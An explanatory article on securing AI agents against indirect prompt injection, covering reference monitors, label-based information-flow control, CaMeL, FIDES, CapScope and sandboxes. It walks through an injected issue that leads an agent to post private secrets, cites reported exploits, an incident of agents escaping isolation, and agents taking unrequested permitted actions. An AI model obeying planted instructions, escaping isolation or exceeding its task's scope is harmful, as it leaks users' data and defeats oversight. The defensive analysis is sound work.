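# What an AI agent framework needs for secure production use, beyond a reference implementation

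## Agents, tool calls and the broker that checks them

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop and connects to tools, so that it can search files, send messages or change records in other systems. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, who can plant instructions in it. Research prototypes such as CaMeL and FIDES have shown that conventional software around the model can stop many of the resulting harmful actions, even when the model follows the planted instructions. Their guarantees depend on conditions that a company has to meet itself when it uses an agent with live accounts and real customers.

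### How an agent works

A language model only turns text into more text. The program that makes it an agent is the *harness*. Before each step, the harness assembles the *context*, which is everything the model will read: the developer's instructions, the user's request, a description of each available tool and a record of what has happened so far. The model may answer with a *tool call*, a short structured piece of text that names a tool and supplies its arguments. The harness then runs the tool, adds the *tool result* to the context and runs the model again. This loop continues until the model produces an answer with no tool call. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic computing in similar terms. Others use the term more loosely, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* acknowledges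 that "agent" has no settled definition.

The model keeps nothing from one session to the next. An agent seems to remember because the harness saves notes to a file or database and copies them into a later context. This *memory* makes long jobs possible, but it can also preserve false statements. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an agent can go on acting on a corrupt premise long after the original source has gone.

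Developers once had to write a separate connector for every service an agent used. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as an open replacement for those connectors (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*), and it has become a common way to attach tools. In their July 2026 release post, its maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An MCP *server* offers tools, such as those for a code-hosting site. The *host* is the application in which the agent runs, and it opens one *client* for each server. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host enforces security policy and keeps the full conversation, while a server receives only the context it needs and should not be able to see into other servers.

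MCP is a set of message formats, so it does not itself enforce this division of duties. Model Context Protocol (2025), the previous revision of the specification, states that the protocol cannot enforce its own security principles. It leaves consent and access control to whoever builds the application.

Picture a software company that publishes one of its code repositories and keeps another private. People outside the company report faults in the public one by opening *issues*, which anyone can write and anyone can read. The company runs an agent with four tools: it can read public issues, read files in the private repository, save notes to memory, and post public comments in reply. (The example adapts one in Microsoft's documentation for its Agent Framework.)

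### One malicious issue

*Prompt injection* is text that an agent reads and its model follows as if it were an instruction from the user. A user can type such text in directly. In the indirect form, which matters more for agents, the text is in a web page, document or tool result that the agent reads.

Alex, who maintains the company's code, asks the agent to go through the new issues. The model calls the issue-reading tool, and the harness puts the newest issue into the context. Most of it is a plausible report of a failed build. In the last paragraph, the attacker claims that a maintainer has approved access to the company's secrets for debugging, and asks for the contents of a private configuration file in a reply. A person would find this request odd in a bug report, but the model receives the whole issue as one run of text, with nothing to mark the request as different in kind from the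 report. If the model follows the request, it calls the file-reading tool, which brings the private file into the context, and then calls the comment tool to post the contents. The company's passwords are then on a public page, although every tool worked correctly and the attacker never logged in to anything.

In *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), the security company Invariant Labs showed that a malicious public issue could make a user's agent leak data from private repositories through the official MCP server for GitHub, the code-hosting site. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the demonstration used no bug in that server; the agent reached the private data because it worked through the user's own account. The researchers called the problem architectural. According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, they said developers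 could avoid it by checking each action before approving it, but suspected that many choose "always allow" instead.

This kind of failure predates language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept a statistics file. The billing records were in the same directory. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost. Hardy explains that the compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's request, and had no way to keep them apart. A *confused deputy* is a program that someone induces to use legitimate authority they lack themselves. The issue-handling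 agent fits this description closely because it has Alex's access to the private repository and takes directions from a context to which any stranger can contribute.

Training the model to ignore every instruction that arrives inside data would break many legitimate tasks. Christodorescu and colleagues note that a tool's documentation is itself outside text that changes what the agent does, and that an agent asked to summarise one issue may rightly read a second because the first refers to it. Legitimate instructions differ from attacks in their source and in how much they change the agent's behaviour, but current agents have little reliable information about the source.

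### A check outside the model

Computer security has an older remedy for an unreliable component, which is to put a reliable one in its path. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, wrote for a US Air Force that wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and he assumed that one of them might be hostile and able to run any program. His answer was the *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. He set three requirements:

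- nobody can tamper with the mechanism;
- it always runs, for every access;
- it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day. The hardware confined each program to its own area of memory, but not when the system's supervisor worked on the program's behalf, so the check did not always run. Counting the supervisor as part of the check would bring it to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

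For an agent, the reference monitor is a *broker*, a component outside the model that receives each requested action, checks it, and carries it out or refuses it. Some systems call it a supervisor or a gateway. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities and security firms, treats the model as untrusted however well its makers trained it. It places the checks at the *action boundary*, the interfaces through which the agent opens files, runs commands, uses the network or writes to stored state.

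Each of Anderson's requirements carries over. The check must always run, which security engineers call *complete mediation*, so the agent can have no route to the private repository or the network that bypasses it. A list of commands that need approval fails this requirement if it is incomplete. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but it allowed one common network utility without approval, and a researcher showed that an injected instruction could use that utility to leak secrets.

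Making the broker tamper-resistant is harder against a model than against an ordinary program's mistakes, because the broker's own code has to process every request from the model, and any request may be hostile. The same paper cites the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which agents under internal evaluation got around their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at both companies.

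The broker must be small, which rules out using a second language model. Nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a probabilistic monitor might correctly refuse 99 per cent of forbidden requests, and an attacker can exploit the remaining one per cent. The attacker can keep trying, because anyone can open another public issue. If each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A real attacker would do better by learning from the failures.

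The *trusted computing base* is all the parts that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. With a broker in place, it includes the host's operating system, the isolation around the agent, the broker and the policy it applies. It excludes the model and, generally, tools and their results, unless enforcement depends on them. Anderson's remark about exceptions still applies. If engineers exempt a program from the check, that program becomes part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standard.

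Even a perfect monitor cannot ensure that the system always knows who each user is; Anderson assumed that it does. The monitor also cannot ensure that its policy expresses what the user or the company wanted, a problem that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists as an open research question.

### Two labels and a rule for combining them

A list of permissions would not have protected the company's passwords, because Alex's agent is allowed both to read private files and to post comments. The harm came from doing one after the other. *Information-flow control* deals with such sequences by labeling data and checking the labels before an action.

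An *integrity label* records whether an attacker could have influenced a piece of data. In the simplest scheme it has two values, trusted and untrusted. A *confidentiality label* records who may learn the data, and the most useful form of it is a set of permitted readers. When the system derives something new from several pieces of data, it computes the new label as follows:

- if any input is untrusted, the result is untrusted;
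- the permitted readers of the result are those who may read every input, that is, the intersection of the sets.

If a message draws on inputs with reader sets R₁ to Rₙ, the broker allows it only when its audience D lies within R₁ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* illustrates this with an assistant that answers Alex's mail. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, which only the two of them may read. Marco, who may not see the figures yet, has written to ask about them. A reply that draws on both messages has the permitted readers {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the assistant must not send it to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco in, the intersection would be {Alex, Marco} and the assistant could send the reply.

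In ordinary software, an analyst can often trace which input affected which output. A language model mixes everything in its context, and there is not yet a reliable way to tell which sentence of an issue shaped which word of a comment. The cautious approach is to give the whole context one label that combines the labels of everything that has entered it, and to apply that label to every call the model makes. Within a session, the label can only become stricter unless someone with the authority makes an exception.

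### The same issue with a broker

With a broker between Alex's agent and its four tools, the broker's policy for comments would be the audience rule above. Anyone can read a public comment, so everyone must be permitted to read whatever goes into it.

| Event | Broker's decision | Label of the context afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alex asks for a review of new issues | none needed | trusted; anyone may read |
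| Model requests the public issue | allow | untrusted; anyone may read |
| Model requests the private configuration file | allow | untrusted; only company engineers may read |
| Model requests a public comment containing the file | refuse, or ask Alex | unchanged |
| Model requests a note in memory about the issue | allow, and store the label with the note | unchanged |

By the third row, the model is already following the footer's instructions. The broker allows the file to be read because reading it discloses nothing outside the company, and it refuses the comment without judging whether the issue looked suspicious. This refusal doesn't depend on the integrity label. The label would matter if the company added a tool that edits code, because a sensible policy would refuse edits while a stranger's text was in the context, even if nothing confidential was.

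The last row is easy to overlook. If the memory store saves the note's text without its label, next week's session may treat an attacker's sentence as the company's own. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in ChatGPT's macOS app that let text from an untrusted page get into the app's stored memories. The stored text then caused the app to send the user's later conversations to an attacker's server.

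The broker also blocks some legitimate comments. If the issue is honest and the agent reads the private code to answer it well, the labels are the same as in the theft, so the broker blocks the helpful comment too. Nor does the broker prevent every abuse. While the context holds only the public issue, an attacker may still get the agent to post something false or foolish, because posting public text on a public page breaks no rule about readers. The company could forbid comments from any untrusted context, but then its agent could never answer an issue.

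### Implementations, architectures and frameworks

Anyone who wants such a broker will find material under several names, and it promises its users quite different things.

A *reference implementation* is code that its authors publish to show that a design works and to let others reproduce the result. The repository for Microsoft's *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* is one example. It is a tutorial notebook of text and runnable code that accompanies the FIDES research paper. Readers can expect the code to illustrate the paper's ideas, but they can't expect support when it fails.

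A *reference architecture* describes the parts of a system and how they should fit together, often without code. *Design principles*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, is guidance of this kind. It advises giving each agent its own identity and dividing memory along trust boundaries, and it warns that the agent itself is not a trust boundary. Such guidance is meant to provide sound advice, but the reader has to build the system and is responsible for any mistakes in building it.

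A *production framework* is software that real users depend on, with many customers on the same installation, live credentials, stored state, regular updates and an operator who is responsible for it. It comes with promises about its future. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which is a protocol rather than a framework, made this kind of promise with its July 2026 release. They committed to leave at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it, so that companies can plan their upgrades.

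Some published software falls between a reference implementation and a production system. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) announced label checking in its Agent Framework, and Microsoft still marks the feature as experimental. A demonstration can start with one user, an empty memory and a few hand-labelled tools, but the company in the example has to keep its labels, credentials and broker in order for every employee whose account the agent uses, including after each update.

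## What research prototypes prove and what they assume

The broker that protects Alex's company is blunt because once a stranger's issue enters the context, the issue's label restricts every later call. CaMeL and FIDES reduce this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. They take the idea from programmer Simon Willison, who proposed in 2023 to divide an assistant between two models. A *privileged model* talks to the user and may call tools, while a *quarantined model* reads untrusted material and has no tools. Software stores the quarantined model's answers under names such as "summary 1". The privileged model can then have the software show summary 1 to the user without seeing the text.

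### CaMeL: a plan written before the data arrives

Willison's division stops a planted instruction from choosing a tool, but the instruction can still affect what the tool receives. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document at the address in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address, so an attacker who can write in them can make it return a different one. The assistant still follows the user's plan, but sends the document to the attacker. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), the Google DeepMind paper that introduced CaMeL, describes this weakness, and Willison accepts it as a flaw in his design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

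CaMeL deals with it by recording where every value came from:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request, with no outside data, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. To send Bob a reminder, for example, the program fetches the user's latest email, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address and calls the email tool with the answer.
2. CaMeL's own interpreter runs this program and makes the tool calls.
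3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter hands the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value of a set type, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter attaches tags, called *capabilities*, to each value. They record its sources and its permitted readers. A value inherits the tags of whatever went into it, so Bob's address counts as coming from the email.
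5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs the policy for that tool. The policy for email might allow an address that the user already trusts and ask the user about any other.

The policies are ordinary Python functions. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), an extension of CaMeL, explains that each function receives the requested call, its arguments and their tags, and returns a decision to allow or deny the call, with a reason. It also explains that the system prompt, the user's prompt and the output of some tools are trusted in CaMeL.

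In Alex's case, the request for the company's secrets would reach only the quarantined model, which cannot open the private repository. The request could still distort the summary that Alex reads. The privileged model has to plan the work without reading any of the issues. Its program can branch on what the quarantined model returns, but the privileged model has to anticipate those cases when it writes the program.

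The usual test for such systems is AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated workspace, travel, banking and Slack accounts. It has 97 ordinary tasks and a set of attacks that plant instructions in the data the agent reads during those tasks. According to the CaMeL paper, the system solved 77 per cent of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent.

Other groups have measured a larger drop in completed tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports running the released CaMeL code through an adapter. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The adapter may have caused some of the failures, so this result can't simply replace the published one. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that CaMeL's completion rate on the banking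 tasks halves when its policy checks are on. Those checks would stop the altered address in Bob's case, so a completion rate measured without them is little help to a company judging secure use.

CaMeL also uses more tokens, the word fragments by which providers charge, than an undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) compared the two on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o and found that CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens for the median task. The increase in output was far larger in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which applied the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Over the evaluation, input tokens rose from about 1.8 million to 2.95 million, while output tokens rose from about 13,000 to 456,000, roughly 35 times as many. The planner produced most of the output because its programs had to cover every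 path the navigation might take.

### How far the proofs reach

CaMeL offers less than the phrase "provable security" can suggest. The CaMeL paper argues that the design is secure but proves no theorem about the programs that the interpreter runs, and it calls formal treatment a "crucial direction" for later work. Garby and colleagues found two gaps in how CaMeL tracks information. First, if a secret decides whether a line of the program runs, skipping the line also reveals something about the secret, but CaMeL puts no label on the value that the line would have changed. Second, when a policy stops a program, ordinary code outside the interpreter tries again, and that code has no labels. Whether the policy stops the program can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the secret piece by piece.

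Some later proofs do apply to agents of this type. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives machine-checked results for two-model agents, including one that handles private notes and public email. With tags on its data, that agent stays secure however the quarantined model behaves. But the proof covers only one plan, and CaMeL's privileged model writes a new one for each request. Garby and colleagues avoid this limit with a small programming language in which every value carries a label. They used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify a secrecy guarantee for every program in the language, including programs that a model writes while the agent runs.

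According to SourcePulse's *camel-prompt-injection by google-research*, a summary of the code repository, the released CaMeL code is a research artifact for reproducing the paper's results. Its authors plan no support or bug fixes, and they caution that the interpreter may contain bugs and may not be fully secure. The interpreter is CaMeL's broker, so a bug there could undermine even a carefully written policy.

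### FIDES: a context label and hidden variables

Microsoft's FIDES keeps the ordinary agent loop but changes what goes into the model's context. It does this in the *planner*, the part of the harness that builds each context and passes on the calls the model requests.

The planner keeps a running label, C, for the whole context, as in the example of the malicious issue. When a tool returns a result with label L, the planner adds it to the context as usual if L is no stricter than C. If L is stricter, a basic label tracker would still add the result and raise the context's label to C ⊔ L, the combination of the two. FIDES instead stores the result and its label in a *variable* and shows the model only the variable's name, so the context's label stays at C. The planner can do this field by field, which lets the model read the trusted parts of a record while the untrusted parts stay hidden.

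The model can pass a variable's name to a tool, and the planner fills in the content just before the call. The content keeps its own label, so a policy can require a trusted recipient even when the message text came from an untrusted source. The model can also query a quarantined model about the variable and receive the answer in a new variable. If the next step depends on the content, the model can *inspect* the variable, which adds the content to the context and raises the context's label.

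Inspecting a stranger's full text would expose the deciding model to any instructions in it, so FIDES lets the planner restrict the quarantined model's answer to a short form. Suppose Alex wants the agent to open a ticket if the newest issue reports a failed build. The quarantined model may answer only yes or no, and the planner inspects that answer. An attacker who controls the issue controls one bit of what the deciding model sees. With a choice among k options, the attacker controls at most log₂ k bits. A company's policy can accept untrusted data this small because one bit can't hold a useful instruction. However, the attacker can still make the agent open a needless ticket.

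FIDES checks a policy before each tool call. For a consequential action, such as a payment, the policy can require that everything that influenced the call and its arguments was trusted. For a call that sends data, the planner applies the audience rule. Microsoft's researchers point out that this rule limits the harm from a prompt injection but doesn't prevent the injection, since a stranger could still cause the call.

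The formal guarantee for confidentiality is *explicit secrecy*. Imagine two copies of the company's data that agree on everything public and differ only in their secrets. Run the agent on one copy, and let g stand for the combined effect of the tool calls it makes. The guarantee is that applying g to both copies leaves them in agreement on everything public:

d₁ ≈ d₂ implies g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the two copies, and ≈ means that their public parts are the same. The secrets therefore can't flow directly into public data. But g describes a sequence of calls that has already been chosen, and the choice of calls can reveal a secret. If Alex's agent comments on an issue only when a private setting is switched on, the comment reveals that the setting is on. The guarantee also doesn't cover timing or the size of network messages.

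A stronger property, *noninterference*, would cover the choice of calls. The researchers considered it too restrictive because it would in effect stop the agent from writing anything public after it had read anything secret. Their proof also assumes that a model always gives the same output for the same context, although the models in real agents are somewhat random. Garby and colleagues accept that FIDES's concessions are defensible but find them hard to audit. When a policy lets a small value through, a reviewer can't tell from that run whether it was the intended exception or a leak.

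Microsoft's researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and compared it with a *basic planner*, which puts every tool result straight into the context. The figures are the percentages of ordinary tasks each planner completed when there was no attack.

| Planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
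| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The basic planner's simple average across the four environments falls from 84 per cent to 42 per cent when the checks are on, and FIDES brings it back up to 50. With o1, a stronger OpenAI reasoning model, FIDES's advantage over the basic planner with checks grew from 8 to 16 per cent, mainly because o1 made better use of variables.

Much of the remaining loss is deliberate. In about 44 per cent of the banking tasks and 43 per cent of the Slack tasks, the right next step depends on data that the agent has to read first. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES blocks the resulting payment. The evaluation left out the restricted yes-or-no answers, so it doesn't show how many of these tasks those answers would recover.

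The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the basic planner without checks and none against any planner with them. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still recorded three successes against FIDES. When the researchers read the wrongly scored cases, they found that the policy had already blocked the call in some. In others, the attacker had only changed the wording of a text or done something the policy allowed, such as sending a Slack message without a link. The count of zero therefore covers only policy violations, and an attacker could still have falsified a summary. The attacks were also a fixed set, and someone who studied the defence might do better.

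### From a secure prototype to a secure product

Developers have begun to build on both designs. Microsoft has added label checks to its Agent Framework, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several agents. A company that does the same may be tempted to argue that the prototype is secure, that its product uses the prototype's design, and that the product is therefore secure. The argument works only if five premises hold:

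- **Complete mediation.** Every action that the agent can take goes through the broker.
- **Properly delegated authority.** The credentials behind a tool allow no more than the user has delegated.
- **Labels that persist.** Data keeps its labels when the system stores it and reads it back.
- **An uncompromised broker.** Attackers can't reach the broker or the keys it holds.
- **Correct labels and policies.** The labels match where the data really came from and who may read it, and the policies forbid what the company wants to forbid.

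A benchmark already provides all five. AgentDojo's tools are functions inside a test program, and the agent can change the simulated bank account only by asking the harness to call one of them, so mediation is complete before anyone adds a defence. FIDES's formal model has the same structure, with a single loop that makes every tool call. In a company, a coding agent often has a command line as well. If Alex's agent can open the private file with a command that bypasses the broker, the file's text enters the context without a label, and the broker has no basis for blocking a comment that contains it. The theorem still holds for the loop, but it doesn't cover commands the agent runs outside it.

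Authority is just as simple in a simulation. A payment in AgentDojo only changes a record in the test environment, so it needs no bank credential, and the payment tool can do only what it was programmed to do. By contrast, the company's comment tool has to log in to the code-hosting site with a key, which may also open every private repository. If the broker approves a harmless comment, a faulty or malicious tool could use the same key for something that Alex never delegated. AgentDojo also has no departing employees or stolen keys, so nobody has to withdraw a permission while an agent is using it.

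Each AgentDojo task is a single session, so labels do not have to persist between sessions. FIDES keeps its variables and their labels in the planner's memory until the task ends. Its formal model includes stored data, but assumes that every stored item has a label and that the label changes whenever a tool writes to the item. A researcher can meet that assumption with a table inside the test program, but the company would have to meet it in every database, file store and search index its agent uses, including those also written to by software that doesn't support labels.

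The attacker in these tests can only plant text in emails, files and messages. CaMeL's interpreter and the simulated tools run as part of one experiment, with the model providers' keys in a settings file beside the code. That is a sensible way to reproduce a paper, but in production, a faulty tool that shared a process with the broker could alter a label or copy a key, and the policy checks would continue without detecting it. Even verified code depends on what surrounds it. Garby and colleagues proved their results about the actual program that calls the model, but they list as a limitation their assumption that all data sources are inside that program.

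The benchmark's most favorable assumptions concern labels. AgentDojo doesn't include any, so Microsoft's researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This gives a clear baseline, but it means none of the attacks could arrive through a field marked as trusted. A company doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. The researchers also treated only an email's sender and recipients as able to read it, though they acknowledge that someone might have shared it more widely.

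The CaMeL paper concedes that users have to write and maintain its security policies, and that repeated requests for approval wear people down. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he struggles to think through such policies himself. CaMeL's policies also have no natural way to express a duty that the agent must meet later, because each policy checks a single tool call when it happens. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that wants every incident ticket resolved or escalated before the agent finishes. Their extension checks such rules against the whole plan before any tool runs.

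A policy can also fail while every proof about the system holds. The agent that Garby and colleagues built in their own language resisted attacks in all but 2 of 1,296 attacked runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. In both failures, the model's plan had used *endorsement*, which explicitly declares untrusted data trusted in that language. The tool checks then accepted the data, as their rules required. The guarantee fully covers plans without endorsements, but it doesn't help a company decide which endorsements are wise.

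### Fifty papers on agent security

Few researchers have tested these premises. For *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues searched the leading conferences in software engineering, security and machine learning, as well as preprint servers and scholarly databases. They used 14 search strings and covered work from January 2023 to March 2026, plus some older papers on foundations such as browser isolation. After screening titles, abstracts and full texts, they kept 50 papers, 45 of which deal directly with agent security. Only 10 of the 50 had appeared in peer-reviewed venues, and 37 were preprints.

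Twelve defences, including CaMeL and FIDES, were compared against ten properties that a production platform should have. The counts below include defences that only partly address a property.

| Property | Defences that address it, out of 12 |
| --- | --- |
| Checks on tool use | 11 |
| Isolation of untrusted input | 6 |
| Expressive policies | 6 |
| Containment of running tools | 2 |
| Readiness for deployment | 2 |
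| Recovery after an incident | 2 |
| Verified origin of tools and components | 1 |
| Integrity of memory | 0 |

CaMeL gets full credit for isolating input and checking tool use, partial credit for its policies, and none for the other seven properties. FIDES does slightly better, with full credit for its policies and partial credit for keeping records that an auditor could use. The wider literature has the same imbalance. Chen and colleagues count 7 papers on deployment, 3 on memory, and only one that reports direct experience of running a defence in a deployed product.

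One analyst coded all the papers, as the authors acknowledge, so nobody knows how much a second reader would have agreed. A zero in the table means this analyst found nothing on the subject in twelve papers, and some of those judgements are open to dispute. For example, FIDES's formal model labels stored data, although its experiments never carry a label from one session to the next. The search stopped in March 2026, so it misses anything published later.

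The review examined ten benchmarks, including AgentDojo, and all ten run in a single session. One includes attacks that poison an agent's memory, but it doesn't measure whether the poisoning persists into later sessions. None declares permissions for its tools, so none can check whether a tool exceeds them. None measures how long a system takes to recover from an attack, and none withdraws a permission and then checks whether the agent has lost it.

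## Isolating the agent so that every action passes the broker

Suppose Alex's company gives its agent a command line so that it can reproduce the build failures that people report. The agent can now run the project's tests, which are programs that can open files and make network connections directly through the operating system, with no tool call for the broker to check. If an outsider has contributed a malicious test, it can read the private configuration file and send the contents away, while the broker's records show only one approved command. Complete mediation therefore depends on isolating the programs the agent runs as well as checking its tool calls.

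### A permission check inside the harness

The harness is the easiest place to put a check, because it already handles every tool call. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) presents CapScope, a careful check of this kind for coding agents. An ordinary permission list for a whole task has to include everything that any part of the task needs, and CapScope addresses this weakness.

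Their example is a team of agents repairing a program. One agent coordinates, a *runner* runs the tests, a *patcher* edits the source code and a *verifier* runs the tests again. A shared list must allow edits to the source code, so the runner may edit it too. But the runner is the agent that reads the test output, where an attacker may have planted an instruction to replace a security key. CapScope gives each agent its own permissions:

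1. Before any agent reads a file, a separate model call receives the user's request and the names of the project's files. It proposes the permissions that the task will need.
2. Ordinary code checks the proposal and freezes it as a ceiling for the whole task.
3. When the coordinator delegates a subtask, it requests permissions for the new agent. The harness grants only those that fall within the ceiling.
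4. The harness keeps each agent's permissions outside the model's context and checks every tool call against the permissions of the agent that made it.

A permission is a pair (e, φ), where e is a kind of effect (reading, writing or running a command) and φ is a test on the arguments, such as "the path lies below the source directory". The harness allows a call if the agent holds a pair whose effect matches and whose test accepts the arguments. A delegated permission (e, φ′) must be at least as narrow as a permission (e, φ) in the ceiling, so φ′(a) must imply φ(a) for every argument a. Text an agent reads later can change what the agent asks for, but can't raise the ceiling.

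Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python projects with one bug each. In each run, they planted an instruction in one of five places: the project's introduction, its instruction file for agents, a reusable prompt file, a comment in the code or the test output. The instruction asked for plausible project work that the repair did not need, such as running a utility or writing to a file. They tested each combination of project, place and kind of permission three times. There were four kinds of permission, so this made 300 runs, or 75 for each kind.

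| Permissions | Runs in which the injected action took effect | Repairs completed | Mean time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user's full authority | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| One fixed list for every task | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One list written for each task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed list had almost no effect because it named familiar hazards, such as deleting everything or opening password files, and these attacks looked like normal work. Under CapScope, the model still requested the injected action in 34 of the 75 runs, so most of the protection came from the harness. The three attacks that still succeeded all came through the instruction file for agents. Bouras and colleagues trace such failures to permissions wider than the subtask needed, or to injected text that influenced what the coordinator delegated.

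Five runs reached the 15-minute limit, which raised CapScope's mean time; its median was 208 seconds. Models that kept trying after a refusal accounted for some of the extra time, but the experiment did not measure how much. Only two of the seven failed repairs came from a ceiling that was too narrow. In two others, the runner proposed the right edit but it was never passed to the patcher. In the last three, the tests passed but the session ran out of time.

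CapScope checks a command only before it starts. Its designers state that a permitted command can still run code from the repository, since pytest, the usual test program for Python, loads the project's own modules. Search commands can also read files outside the directories that the agent's file-reading tool may open. The designers therefore want the process to run in a sandbox as well. Every attack in their evaluation was an instruction to the model, so the figure of 3 in 75 doesn't measure the danger from Alex's malicious test, which needs no help from the model once it is running.

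### What each boundary shares with the host

A *sandbox* is a boundary that the operating system or the hardware enforces on a program and everything it starts. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host computer's software the confined program can reach. The most important part of that software is the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. A program makes a *system call* to the kernel to open a file, start another program or use the network. An attacker who can exploit a kernel bug can usually take over the whole machine.

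Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, compare their own process sandbox with the main alternatives. The start-up times below are their approximate figures.

| Boundary | What the agent's code shares with the host | Start-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same process as the harness | the harness's memory, keys, files and network access | none |
| Separate process with rules in the kernel | the host's kernel, and the files and connections that the rules allow | 6–30 ms |
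| Container | the host's kernel, though with its own view of files, processes and network | 300 ms |
| User-space kernel, such as gVisor | a reduced part of the host's kernel, because a second kernel handles the program's system calls | 200 ms |
| Small virtual machine, such as Firecracker | the hardware and a small program that manages the virtual machine | 100 ms |

Running the agent in a separate process offers little protection without rules that limit what the process can access. The separation keeps the agent's code out of the harness's memory, but an ordinary process still has all of its user's rights and may inherit the harness's keys.

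Containers are more familiar and come with ready tools for packaging software. However, *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on the Kubernetes cluster system, warns that one vulnerability in the shared kernel is enough for an agent to escape its container. gVisor reduces this exposure but slows programs that make many system calls. Wang and Zheng add that some build tools depend on details of the real kernel that gVisor does not reproduce exactly.

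A small virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker has to break out of the program that manages the machine before reaching the host. Amazon's cloud runs customers' code this way in two of its services, according to *SideKernel* (2026), which presents such a sandbox for Apple computers. The paper cautions that sandboxes cannot always be ranked by whether they have their own kernel. Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS, shares the host's kernel but enforces a detailed policy inside it, and whether it is weaker than a virtual machine depends on which attacks one expects.

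Start-up time matters because an agent may run dozens of commands a minute, and a person waiting would notice a delay of 300 milliseconds on each. Wang and Zheng therefore built a sandbox that starts in about 6 milliseconds. The virtual-machine figure is less certain than the table suggests, since *Tracekit Box* (2026), which gives every agent job its own Firecracker machine, reports a start-up time in the low hundreds of milliseconds. A company can avoid most of the delay by starting one machine per session or keeping a pool of machines running.

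Many agents have much weaker boundaries. In *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, Wei (2026) examined 70 publicly available agent projects from a list fixed on 23 March 2026. In 17 per cent, the agent's tools ran on the host with no isolation. Another 45 per cent used a separate process, 31 per cent used containers and 7 per cent used WebAssembly, a format for running code inside a restricted environment. About three in five projects therefore had no boundary stronger than an ordinary process. Wei used AI assistants to search the code and had people check the findings, with a second human review of 15 projects. Nearly all the projects were open source, so the figures may not hold for closed commercial products.

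As Aravind notes in *AgentWall* (2026), containers and virtual machines restrict an environment but do not check whether a particular command suits the user's task. If Alex's agent runs in a virtual machine and is allowed to post public comments, the virtual machine will not stop it from posting a comment that contains the company's passwords, even if the boundary is perfect.

Most permission systems establish whether an agent may perform a type of action, but not whether the user wants it now. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a review of 39 papers on this layer, describes an experiment with harmless tasks. When the experimenters removed the sentence stating the task's limits, the rate at which Claude Code took actions that it had permission for but nobody had requested rose from zero to 17.1 per cent.

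Rashidi found five papers on isolation and six on access control. None compared the two approaches on the same attacks, so the papers give a company little guidance on which to prioritize.

### Names and the objects behind them

*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) combines the two approaches in a macOS prototype called Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC). Commey assumes that an attacker controls the model, the harness around it and any code the agent writes, and may also have placed files in the project beforehand.

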